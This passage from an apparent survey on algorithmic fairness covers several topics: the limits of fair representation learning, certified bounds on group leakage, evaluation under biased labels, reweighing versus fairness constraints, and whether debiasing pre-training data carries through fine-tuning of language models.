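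Methods that leaked group membership often still looked fair. On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the other seven methods, yet AutoML could still recover people's ethnicity from its representations. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when group and label are related, a classifier that predicts the label poorly will also tend to treat the groups alike. A classifier that accepts people by coin toss, for example, has the same expected acceptance rate for every group, whatever Z contains.

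McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) noted in *Provably Fair Representations* that a bank interested only in accurate predictions has an incentive to test a representation with a weak model, because that makes the representation look fair.

Cerrato and colleagues think the leaks weaken the best reason for using these methods. A developer who only wants fair decisions has simpler options, including separate cutoffs for each group if the law allows them. Representations have the added advantage that a trusted party can give them to anyone, but this is safe only if Z does not reveal the group.

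### When the population changes

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that even if the representation Z is independent of group membership A in the population the encoder's designer studied, that independence can fail for the next set of applicants.

An encoder could reduce each person's record to "high" or "low", with half of each group in the designer's population encoded as high. A vendor could then use the same encoder to fill a new job, accepting everyone encoded as high.

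| | Group a: share high | Group b: share high | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's population | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Applicants for the new job | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

The encoder treats each person exactly as before, and nobody's suitability has changed. The job simply attracted different members of each group.

Any rule that accepts some people and rejects others can produce a 100-point gap between the groups' acceptance rates in some population. If an accepted person and a rejected person belong to different groups, a population made up only of people like these two has that gap. If both belong to the same group, anyone from the other group has the opposite outcome to one of them, and those two form the required pair. A representation prevents this only if it gives everyone the same Z, which makes it useless.

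Real applicant pools are rarely so extreme, and the theorem does not give the size of the gap after an ordinary change. A change in the groups' sizes alone does not break demographic parity, because parity compares rates within each group. Lechner and colleagues give the example of an encoder designed on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 and 37 applicants. Parity would still hold if those applicants were typical of their groups, but they may not be.

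The two-line proof of the guarantee is still correct, because it assumes a fixed distribution of Z within each group. The proof doesn't use labels, so within one population the same representation can serve any number of prediction tasks. Lechner and colleagues accept this, and point out that earlier successes came from designers who had access to the population on which they measured fairness. Someone who reuses an encoder on another population should therefore check again whether Z is related to A, which requires knowing the new applicants' groups but not their outcomes.

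Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even when the population stays the same. Suppose Z allows perfect prediction of two different labels: who will repay a loan and who will stay in a job. A vendor could use the repayment predictor to predict who will stay in a job, or the reverse. If Z guarantees equalized odds for every classifier, both uses must satisfy it. Lechner and colleagues prove that both can do so only if each label has the same base rate in both groups. The proof assumes perfect prediction, so it doesn't rule out the partial improvements that Madras and colleagues found when they reused an encoder to predict ten kinds of insurance claim.

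### What a bound on leakage can promise

McNamara and colleagues propose dividing the work between a data producer such as a credit bureau, a user such as a bank, and a government regulator. The producer would give the regulator the same limit on disparity as Madras and colleagues', expressed through the adversary's errors:

largest possible gap = 1 − 2 × lowest balanced error rate

The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates when someone guesses group membership A from the representation Z. If the lowest achievable rate is 45 per cent, the gap between the groups' decision rates can be at most 10 percentage points. This limit is exact because a vendor who used the best guesses as decisions would reach it.

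A second version of the bound uses entropy, the uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known. For two groups of equal size, complete uncertainty is 1 bit. If 0.99 bits remain, the bound still allows a gap of almost 12 points, so this version gives a weak guarantee unless Z contains almost no information about A.

Both bounds describe the true population, but a producer has only a sample. With a neural encoder, nobody can compute the best guesser exactly, and using another trained network in its place brings back the original problem. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) therefore set out what a practical certificate needs. It must hold with high probability for the producer's finite dataset, without assumptions about the population or the vendor's model. Someone must also have computed it on real data and obtained a limit below 100 points, the largest possible gap.

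Fair normalizing flows, which Balunović and others introduced, come close. A normalizing flow is a reversible network that makes it possible to calculate how likely each value of Z is. Although the network is reversible, it can hide the group if each group has its own mapping, so that people from different groups end up with the same Z. The method's certificate covers any vendor's model, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how the original features are distributed. Jovanović and colleagues say such an estimate is possible only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the distribution is smooth. The producer also has to know each new person's group to compute their Z.

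### Noisy encoders and finite cells

The noisy encoders in EvalFRL resisted a strong attack by AutoML, but this doesn't prove that they would resist every attack. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* gives a theoretical reason to expect noise to help. It proves that limiting the mutual information between Z and A limits the gap that any classifier can produce, and it trains a noisy encoder to keep that information low.

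The study scored each method by the range of accuracy and demographic parity combinations it offered, with 1 as the maximum. On Adult, Madras and colleagues' method scored 0.235 when the vendor used logistic regression but only 0.089 with a random forest, a more flexible model. The noisy encoder scored 0.309 and 0.303, so its results depended much less on the vendor's choice of model. Jovanović and colleagues object that the limit still depends on a quantity that nobody can compute exactly from a finite sample. Noise can also lead to different decisions for identical applicants.

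FARE, Jovanović and colleagues' own method, gives up continuous representations instead. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same Z. The best guesser is then easy to find, because in each cell it picks the group that is over-represented there. Suppose there are three cells:

| | Share of group a | Share of group b |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 50% | 40% |
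| Cell 2 | 30% | 30% |
| Cell 3 | 20% | 30% |

The largest gap a vendor can create is 10 points, by accepting everyone in cell 1 and rejecting everyone in cell 3. More powerful software would not widen the gap, since nothing distinguishes the people within a cell.

These shares come from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for error. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in cell 1 would run from about −4 to 24 points with 100 people from each group, and from about 9 to 11 points with 10,000 from each. The certificate is the upper limit of a similar calculation across all the cells, and it holds for any vendor's model.

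On real datasets, FARE's certified limits were sometimes lower than the gaps researchers had measured for older methods, and its trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were comparable. However, a vendor must treat everyone in a cell alike, even if their original records differed greatly. FARE can also certify equalized odds by repeating the calculation among people with the same label, but the producer then needs the labels, and the certificate covers only the task those labels are for. Either certificate applies only to the population the producer sampled, so a lender whose applicant pool changes needs a new one.

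## Whether the test data share the bias of the training data

Most of the benchmarks that ranked pre-processing behind later corrections split one set of records at random into training and test data. Any prejudice in the training labels is then in the test labels too, so a model that doesn't reproduce it scores lower. Defenders of pre-processing reply that they want a model that does well where the bias is absent, not one that predicts the biased labels, and that biased test records can't measure this.

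Suppose 100 people from each group apply to the hiring company, and 60 in each group would do the job well. Managers review group a fairly but mark down 20 of the 60 good employees in group b, so the recorded base rates are 60 per cent for group a and 40 per cent for group b.

| | Accepted from a / b | Accuracy on the reviews | Accuracy on actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reproduces the reviews | 60 / 40 | 100% | 90% |
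| Model that finds the good employees | 60 / 60 | 90% | 100% |

A benchmark built from the company's records would rank the first model higher. That ranking would be right if the reviews were accurate, but we can't tell from the records alone whether they were. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness measures, including equal false positive rates, also take the test labels as true. Researchers often admit that labels might be biased, but they rarely measure by how much.

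### The price of equal acceptance rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the least that demographic parity can cost. If a classifier accepts both groups at the same rate, then

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ |p_a − p_b|

where p_a and p_b are the base rates. If these differ, a single acceptance rate can't match both, so the classifier must misclassify some people. The bound holds for every algorithm, and at least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more.

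In the hiring example, the recorded base rates differ by 20 percentage points. The second model meets the bound exactly, with no recorded errors in group a and 20 per cent in group b. The base rates for actual performance are equal, so the bound is zero. The error that parity makes unavoidable therefore depends on which labels one uses for scoring.

If a gap in acceptance rates remains, the bound falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset. In their data, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women had high incomes, a difference of 19.7 points. They trained a neural network against an adversary and varied the adversary's weight.

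| Adversary's weight | Gap in positive predictions | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Lowest sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 11.3 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 16.9 |

Even the unmodified network made far more errors than the bound requires. A network that already makes errors can close part of the gap by changing which errors it makes. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Increasing the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The base rates can't explain that loss of accuracy, so it probably comes from the training method.

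The bound also does not account for group size. About two-thirds of the people in the data were men, so a classifier could in principle satisfy parity with an overall error of 6.4 per cent by classifying every man correctly and 19.7 per cent of women wrongly.

### Why a random split leaves fair representations nothing to gain

Differing base rates are only one way in which group information can help predict a label. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, cover the others by dividing the features in two. X_task contains the features that the condition itself causes, and X_group those that the group attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion belongs to X_task and the colour of the surrounding skin to X_group. They call data unbiased if

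P(Y | X_task, X_group) = P(Y | X_task)

which means that skin colour doesn't help to predict the label once the lesion is known. There are three basic ways for this to fail:

- **Presentation.** The same disease looks different in different groups, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later, when the disease is more advanced.
- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group than in another.
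- **Annotation.** Doctors label the groups differently, for example because the groups attend hospitals with different diagnostic practices.

Some of these differences are real and useful, such as when a disease is more common in one sex. An expert has to judge which differences are spurious, and the rest of the argument concerns the spurious ones.

Jones and colleagues call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. They call it harmless if it contains as much information about the test labels as the original features do. Their proof that it can't be both on a random split has three steps:

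1. A well-trained ordinary model keeps only information that helps predict the training labels. It keeps group information only if the training data are biased, so an effective representation requires biased training data.
2. A representation independent of the group can use only X_task. It loses nothing only if X_group adds nothing about the test labels, so a harmless representation requires unbiased test data.
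3. A random split gives the training and test data the same distribution, which can't be both biased and unbiased.

The first step can fail when data are scarce. An ordinary model might then pick up irrelevant clues to the group, and removing them could improve it, much as regularisation does. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters for large models trained on large datasets. Under the proof, any lost information also counts as harm, even if the loss is too small to change a decision. The proof is also no objection to a developer who wants demographic parity for its own sake and accepts worse performance to get it. Zemel and colleagues designed LFR for that purpose.

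The result helps explain why fair representations have done poorly in medical benchmarks. Pfohl and colleagues studied clinical risk prediction in 2021, and Zong and colleagues studied medical imaging in 2023. Both tested fair representations on data with the same distribution as the training data. Jones and colleagues report that the representations consistently did worse than ordinary training or other corrections. Zong and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between representation methods, which suggests that the problem lay in something the methods share.

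### 660 training runs on medical images

The proof does not settle whether fair representations help when the test data lack the bias. To test this, Jones and colleagues used five medical image datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin conditions and one of retinas. Each image had a yes-or-no disease label. The group attributes were sex, age, race and skin type, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute.

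They made three biased versions of the training data for each combination by altering half of the positive cases in one group (women, people over 60, non-white people or people with darker skin). They then compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, one of which compares the groups only among people with the same label. With four versions of the data, three methods and five repetitions per combination, they did 660 training runs in total. They did not alter the test images.

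| Bias added to training data | Change to half of the group's positive cases | Fair representations compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | About equal or worse in both groups |
| Presentation | Blurred the image | More accurate for the altered group, if the images reveal the group clearly |
| Prevalence | Removed the case | Little benefit |
| Annotation | Labelled the case as healthy | Little benefit |

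The results depended heavily on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. When this was hard, fair representations substantially reduced accuracy in both groups, whichever bias the training data contained. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint clues to the group are often hard to separate from signs of disease, so an encoder that discards the clues also discards the signs.

The experiment treats the original images as unbiased, although Jones and colleagues say elsewhere that real datasets usually contain some bias. On unbiased data, an ideal fair representation would have nothing to remove and would do no harm, so the losses in the first row of the table must come either from bias already in the images or from side effects of adversarial training. The experiment can't separate the two. It also didn't test weights, which are better suited to missing and mislabelled cases.

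### Scoring against the true labels

The best evidence for correcting the data comes from studies in which the researchers know the true labels. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticize researchers for considering label bias when they design a fairness method but overlooking it when they evaluate the method. They generated artificial data with a true label and a biased label for each person. They also treated the recorded labels in COMPAS as true and added biased ones. In one version, they removed records until the groups had equal base rates.

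Every model except an ideal comparison model was trained on the biased labels. One correction was Kamiran and Calders's reweighing with logistic regression. A second penalised the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities in the training data, and a third applied the same penalty to a large set of unlabelled records.

When Wick and colleagues scored the models on biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes did worse, which is the familiar trade-off. On the true labels, the corrected models did better than ordinarily trained ones, and their lead grew as the labels became more biased. But when the true base rates in COMPAS were unequal, the corrections reduced true accuracy at low levels of added label bias and improved it only at higher levels.

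Assuming that the truth is equal across groups makes an improvement possible but does not guarantee it. Wick and colleagues make this point in answer to the objection that their reasoning is circular, because equality will of course help if the truth is assumed to be equal. They note that a coin toss also treats the groups equally and is useless. Still, the COMPAS results with unequal base rates show how much depends on the assumption, and Wick and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge whether it fits their case.

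A second experiment kept label bias at 20 per cent but made positive cases from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data than in the test data. Reweighing and the training-data penalty now overcompensated by favouring the disadvantaged group, and accuracy fell as the selection bias grew. The penalty on unlabelled records still worked because those records had no selection bias.

### Which corrections recover the best classifier

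Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove which corrections undo particular kinds of bias. They assume that both groups have the same true base rate, citing evidence that some crimes are about equally common across groups with very different arrest rates. They also assume unlimited data, a classifier that can use group membership, and a bias that affects suitable members of group b at random, whatever their features.

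Suppose group b has 180 applicants, half with strong applications and half with weak ones, and the best classifier accepts the strong ones. The table shows how many applicants the records list as suitable and how many as unsuitable.

| Suitable / unsuitable in group b | Truth | Two-thirds of suitable people missing | Half of suitable people marked unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 60 / 30 | 20 / 30 | 30 / 60 |
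| Weak applications | 30 / 60 | 10 / 60 | 15 / 75 |
| Strong, with each suitable record counted three times | | 60 / 30 | 90 / 60 |
| Weak, with each suitable record counted three times | | 30 / 60 | 45 / 75 |

Under either bias, unsuitable records outnumber suitable ones even among group b's strong applications, so ordinary training rejects everyone in that group. Blum and Stangl's reweighting gives group b's suitable records more weight until they make up half of the group's total weight, the same share as in group a. The required weight is 3 under both biases, and the learner then accepts the strong applications and rejects the weak ones.

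Reweighting can fail when the two kinds of bias occur together. In Blum and Stangl's example, scaled to 80 people, 20 are suitable, all with strong applications. If two-thirds of the 60 unsuitable people are missing from the records and half of the suitable people are marked unsuitable, the records show 10 suitable people out of 40. That is still 25 per cent, the same as in group a, so the weights don't change. But the strong applications are now split 10 to 10, and slightly more mislabelling would make the learner reject them all.

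Training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier in all these cases. In every column of the table, two-thirds of the people recorded as suitable have strong applications, so the best classifier has the same true positive rate in the biased records as in the true data. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejected all of group b would also have to reject all of group a, which produces too many errors if group a is large. For example, the constraint works at any level of bias if group b is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below a third.

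| Correction | Suitable people missing | Suitable people mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, if group a is large enough | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalized odds, if group a is large enough | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Blum and Stangl's reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because the mislabelled people count as false positives. In the example, accepting the strong applications produces a recorded false positive rate of 44 per cent in group b and 33 per cent in group a.

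Blum and Stangl rule out demographic parity too. When suitable people are missing, strong applications make up only 50 of the 120 remaining records in group b, so parity forces the classifier to accept some weak ones. They report similar problems under mislabelling. But mislabelling alone doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier would still accept half of each group and satisfy parity. This fits Wick and colleagues' finding that a parity penalty helped when only the labels were biased.

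*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to other data distributions and types of classifier, provided the best classifier is fair and robust. These results support correcting for bias, but they don't favour doing it before training, because equal opportunity is a condition on predictions that developers usually enforce during or after training.

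### Reweighing under each kind of bias

Kamiran and Calders's weights correct group b less than Blum and Stangl's do, because they move both groups only to the overall base rate. Suppose group a also has 180 applicants, half of them suitable. In group b, a suitable record then counts twice as much as an unsuitable one when people are missing, and 1.8 times as much when they are mislabelled. The estimated chance that a strong applicant from group b is suitable is 57 per cent in the first case and 47 per cent in the second, so reweighing recovers the best classifier only in the first. If group a were three times as large, the overall rate would be closer to the true rate and reweighing would succeed in both cases.

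*How to be fair?* (2024), which Calders co-wrote, also concludes that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias. It cites Wick and colleagues' results as support, although Wick's team drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since reweighing can beat ordinary training on biased labels without recovering the true classifier. The selection experiment also included label bias, so it doesn't test either claim in isolation. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) presents a more elaborate weighting method and proves that training on the weighted data corresponds to training on the true labels, assuming that whoever assigned the labels was biased but otherwise trying to be accurate.

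Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, tested reweighing on simulated loan applications. They created 16 scenarios by varying how many applicants came from each group and how far the lender raised the scores of group a and lowered those of group b. They compared no correction, Kamiran and Calders's weights, manually chosen weights, and Agarwal and colleagues' reduction under either a demographic parity or an equalized odds constraint.

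When the model was trained on all the data at once, the demographic parity constraint was fairest in all 16 scenarios. Kamiran and Calders's weights were second fairest in 9 but never ranked in the top two for predictive performance. The equalized odds constraint had the best predictive performance in 14. When the model learned from small batches as they arrived, an adapted version of the weights and the uncorrected model each ranked first for predictive performance in 6 scenarios, more than any other option. The adapted weights never ranked in the top two for fairness.

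The performance scores are less informative about true accuracy than they might seem, because the labels are the simulated lender's decisions, which include the lender's prejudice. A model still scores better by imitating that prejudice. The groups also differ in wealth and employment from the start, so equal approval rates would not necessarily match what an unprejudiced lender would decide.

### The shortage of clean labels

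Real records rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) provides two sets of labels for the same students. The first comes from people who judged from descriptions whether each student would pass an exam. The researchers had primed these judges, who were biased against male students. The second, fairer set is the students' actual results.

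Defrance and colleagues trained models on the human judgements, using data on 856 students. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on judgements of the same kind, but more accurate when tested on actual exam results. The methods that had looked best on these biased labels did worse on the exam results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method for writing down developers' assumptions about how the labels became biased. In its tests on the student data, rival methods also looked better than they should when scored on the biased labels.

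This is direct evidence that biased test labels can reverse a ranking. But it comes from one small dataset, with a bias that the researchers deliberately provoked, and the exam results may also be somewhat biased. Nobody yet knows whether the rankings on Adult or the ACS tasks would reverse too.

In lending, the data lack repayment outcomes for rejected applicants, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is called the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the usual correction, which weights each observed outcome by the inverse of its chance of being observed. A borrower who had a 2 per cent chance of approval counts as 50 people, so a few unusual cases can dominate the estimate. The correction can't help with people who had no chance of approval, unless the bank starts approving some of them at random.

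Jones and colleagues add that anyone who had a clean dataset could simply train on it. But testing needs far fewer records than training, so a clean test set is easier to obtain. If specialists re-examined 400 patients from each group, a hospital could estimate a model's accuracy in each group to within about 5 percentage points. Comparing the specialists' findings with the original labels would also show how often the labels were wrong in each group, provided the specialists don't share the original doctors' bias.

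## Whether cleaned data carry over to pre-trained models

Developers now train many models in two stages, so a correction made in the first has to last through the second. In pre-training, a network learns from a large general corpus, such as web pages or captioned photographs. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as sorting CVs. Bias transfer is the idea that stereotypes learned in pre-training reappear in the later task. If they do, one organisation could make many later models fairer by cleaning a corpus once, but if the task data matter more, everyone who fine-tunes the model has to correct their own data.

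### Ways to correct text and images

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each sentence that mentions a group, with the group terms swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of "the guy programmed at his computer", which becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". With both sentences in the training data, programming appears equally often with each gender. Like reweighing, CDA weakens the link between the group and everything else in the data, but it does this by adding invented records.

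Some of those records are wrong. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", and "she gave birth in May" has no sensible male copy. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) compared simple swapping with a version in which a language model picks the replacement words and checks the result. For each version, a human judged 100 decisions about whether and how to change a sentence.

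| | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, simple swapping | 40% | 23% | 6% |
| Correct decisions, with checks | 77% | 78% | 46% |
| Sentences changed, simple swapping | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| Sentences changed, with checks | 16% | 2% | 6% |

Gender is easier to balance this way because English sentences often contain a gendered pronoun that is irrelevant to their topic. Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters, so the checks reject nearly every swap of those terms and the imbalance barely shrinks.

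Filtering deletes toxic or stereotyped passages. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) identified the filters described in 55 technical reports on language models and tested their effects. The filters removed harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented, presumably because much of the deleted text mentioned those groups. Balancing adds or drops examples until, say, each occupation appears equally often with each gender.

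Another method edits word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, and differences such as "he" minus "she" point in roughly the same direction, g. If g has length 1, a developer can remove the part of any vector v that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · g) g

The new vector for "nurse" no longer leans towards either gender along g, and the developer trains later models on the new vectors.

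### Balanced data that still carried gender

Early studies found that such corrections often removed less bias than they seemed to. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained models to recognise objects and activities in photographs, using data balanced so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. They then tested how well a separate classifier could guess a person's gender from the labels. The classifier did better with the models' predicted labels than with the true ones, which showed that the models had strengthened the link between labels and gender. Models trained on unbalanced data strengthened it by about the same amount.

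Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled cues may explain this. Suppose men and women cook equally often in the photographs, but children often appear in cooking scenes and nobody has labelled them. A model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the collection, the model will then wrongly label more women than men as cooking.

Another model can still recover the group from debiased word vectors, as it can from fair representations that pass one test. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender before debiasing and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist"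 and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the debiasing method mostly hides the bias.

A third problem is that bias in the vectors may not predict bias in the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two across hundreds of models. They measured bias in the vectors with WEAT, a test that checks, for instance, whether career words are closer to male words than to female ones. They measured bias in the programs as gaps between groups when the programs detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. The two measures rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

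Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both tests and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. Even with vectors whose WEAT score was zero, performance on stereotypical and other pronoun sentences differed by around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

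### Does bias before fine-tuning predict bias after it?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested bias transfer by altering a model before fine-tuning and checking whether the final classifier changed. They used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned it to identify which of 28 occupations a person had, using more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

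For the biographies, they measured bias before fine-tuning by how much more probable the model found "she" than "he" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon". After fine-tuning, they compared the true positive rates for people who use each pronoun. Their debiasing method, which removed gender directions from the model's internal vectors much as the formula for word vectors does, reduced the bias measured before fine-tuning but barely changed the gap in true positive rates. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even a network with no pre-training had much the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

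To find out where the bias came from, they fitted a regression of the form

log(TPR for "she" / TPR for "he") = β₁ × bias before fine-tuning + β₂ × share of "she" biographies in the occupation + controls

| Task | Change | Associated change in final bias |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Bias before fine-tuning falls by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses | True positive ratio rises 0.5% |
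| Biographies | Share of "she" biographies rises 10% | True positive ratio rises 6.5% |
| Comments | Negative sentiment towards a group rises by one standard deviation | False positive rate rises 3.7% |
| Comments | Toxic share of comments mentioning the group rises 10% | False positive rate rises 6.3% |

The task data explained most of the final bias in both cases, but simple corrections to those data also failed. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of both pronouns, and the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). Discarding records can work in large networks where weighting them fails, but here the remaining biographies of women and men still used different words. The share of each pronoun was only a rough indicator of those differences.

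Pre-training did matter when Steed and colleagues removed information from the task data by deleting every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay". Without pre-training, the resulting bias was unrelated to the original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09). With pre-training, the pattern was almost unchanged (0.93), and the model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from insults in its pre-training corpus.

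The final model therefore relearns an association from the task data after someone has cleaned the pre-trained model, and it can also inherit an association from pre-training that someone has deleted from the task data. Skipping pre-training is impractical, because the toxicity classifier's accuracy was 67.4 per cent without it and 94.3 per cent with it.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found contrary evidence in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a model on one task with a bias penalty, then on another without one, and some of the benefit carried over. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* relies on this result when it recommends correcting models upstream. The two findings are compatible because Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network to behave fairly on a task, whereas Steed and colleagues'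 debiasing only removed certain directions from the model's vectors.

### Changing the text that language models learn from

Few researchers have tested cleaned pre-training data directly, because each test means training a model from scratch. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) cut the processor time from more than 500 hours to about 30 by using small models trained on about 100 million words. It measured bias by how often a model scored a stereotyped sentence above an alternative, with 50 per cent as the ideal.

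Adding a copy of every gendered sentence with the genders swapped enlarged the corpus by 59 per cent and clearly reduced bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from the swaps. Deleting all toxic sentences also reduced bias significantly, whereas deleting as many harmless ones did not have the same effect. Using a large language model to make the toxic sentences polite helped surprisingly little, perhaps because that model added its own biases.

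The best results came from a trained model that rewrites references to gender and race at random. Qian and colleagues introduced this method in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), where pre-training on the rewritten text reduced most measured associations. On one benchmark, results improved for gender but not for age. Trhlik and colleagues found that the method reduced bias more than swapping did and slightly improved the pre-trained model's language skills.

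This is good evidence that cleaner text produces a less stereotyped pre-trained model. But Trhlik and colleagues measured bias before any fine-tuning, and Steed and colleagues found that improvements at that stage could fail to carry over. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also warns that such scores can change while later behaviour stays the same. The two can even move in opposite directions. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding toxic text from the web forum 4chan to a clean corpus made the pre-trained model more toxic. Up to a point, though, it also made the model less toxic than its cleaner counterparts once the researchers steered it away from toxicity.

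Görge and colleagues filtered out strong stereotypes, added swapped sentences, and fine-tuned three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the debiased text. They also fine-tuned each model on the unchanged text, a comparison that earlier studies had often left out. Much of the apparent benefit on standard bias tests came from fine-tuning itself. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged text gave better scores than the debiased text on three of the four tests.

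A more specific test did show an effect of the debiased text. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." 100 times for each of 20 occupations. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the published scores converted into shares of gendered words.

| | Male words, stereotypically male jobs | Female words, stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79% | 71% |
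| Fine-tuned on unchanged text | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned with simple swaps | 36% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned with checked swaps | 47% | 74% |

The checked swaps left the stereotypically male jobs almost evenly balanced but slightly strengthened the female stereotype. Görge and colleagues had added copies only for women, the underrepresented group, so the new text showed more women in every kind of job and did nothing to weaken the link between women and nursing. Their corpus was also tiny compared with the one used for pre-training.

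Models that match images with text show a similar limit. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) found that balancing the data helped but did not make later behaviour fair, and that training on balanced data from the start removed associations more effectively than fine-tuning on it later. It recommends combining balanced data with corrections during or after training.

### Later training and prompts

Most people use language models that have had further training to follow instructions and give preferred answers. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through three stages of this training. Each version was asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without being told the worker's gender. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage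 and 3.1 times as high after the last. If half the workers in the pre-trained model's stories were women, about 76 per cent would be women in the final model's stories.

The later training raised the share of women, but the differences between occupations persisted, so the stereotypes remained. An audit of the fine-tuning text would not have predicted the increase, because the text contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Word counts had been better at predicting the effects of pre-training. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that an earlier OLMo model, before any instruction training, closely reproduced the gender proportions in its corpus.

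Later training may also suppress only open prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites studies in which preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. In one, models showed little prejudice when a text mentioned race but a good deal when the writer used African American English.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it is less able to override what the model learned in pre-training. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences containing a pronoun and two occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". The pattern across occupations was nearly the same with and without a prompt, with correlations of at least 0.94. Instruction training also preserved the pattern, with correlations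 of at least 0.98 in the two models they checked.

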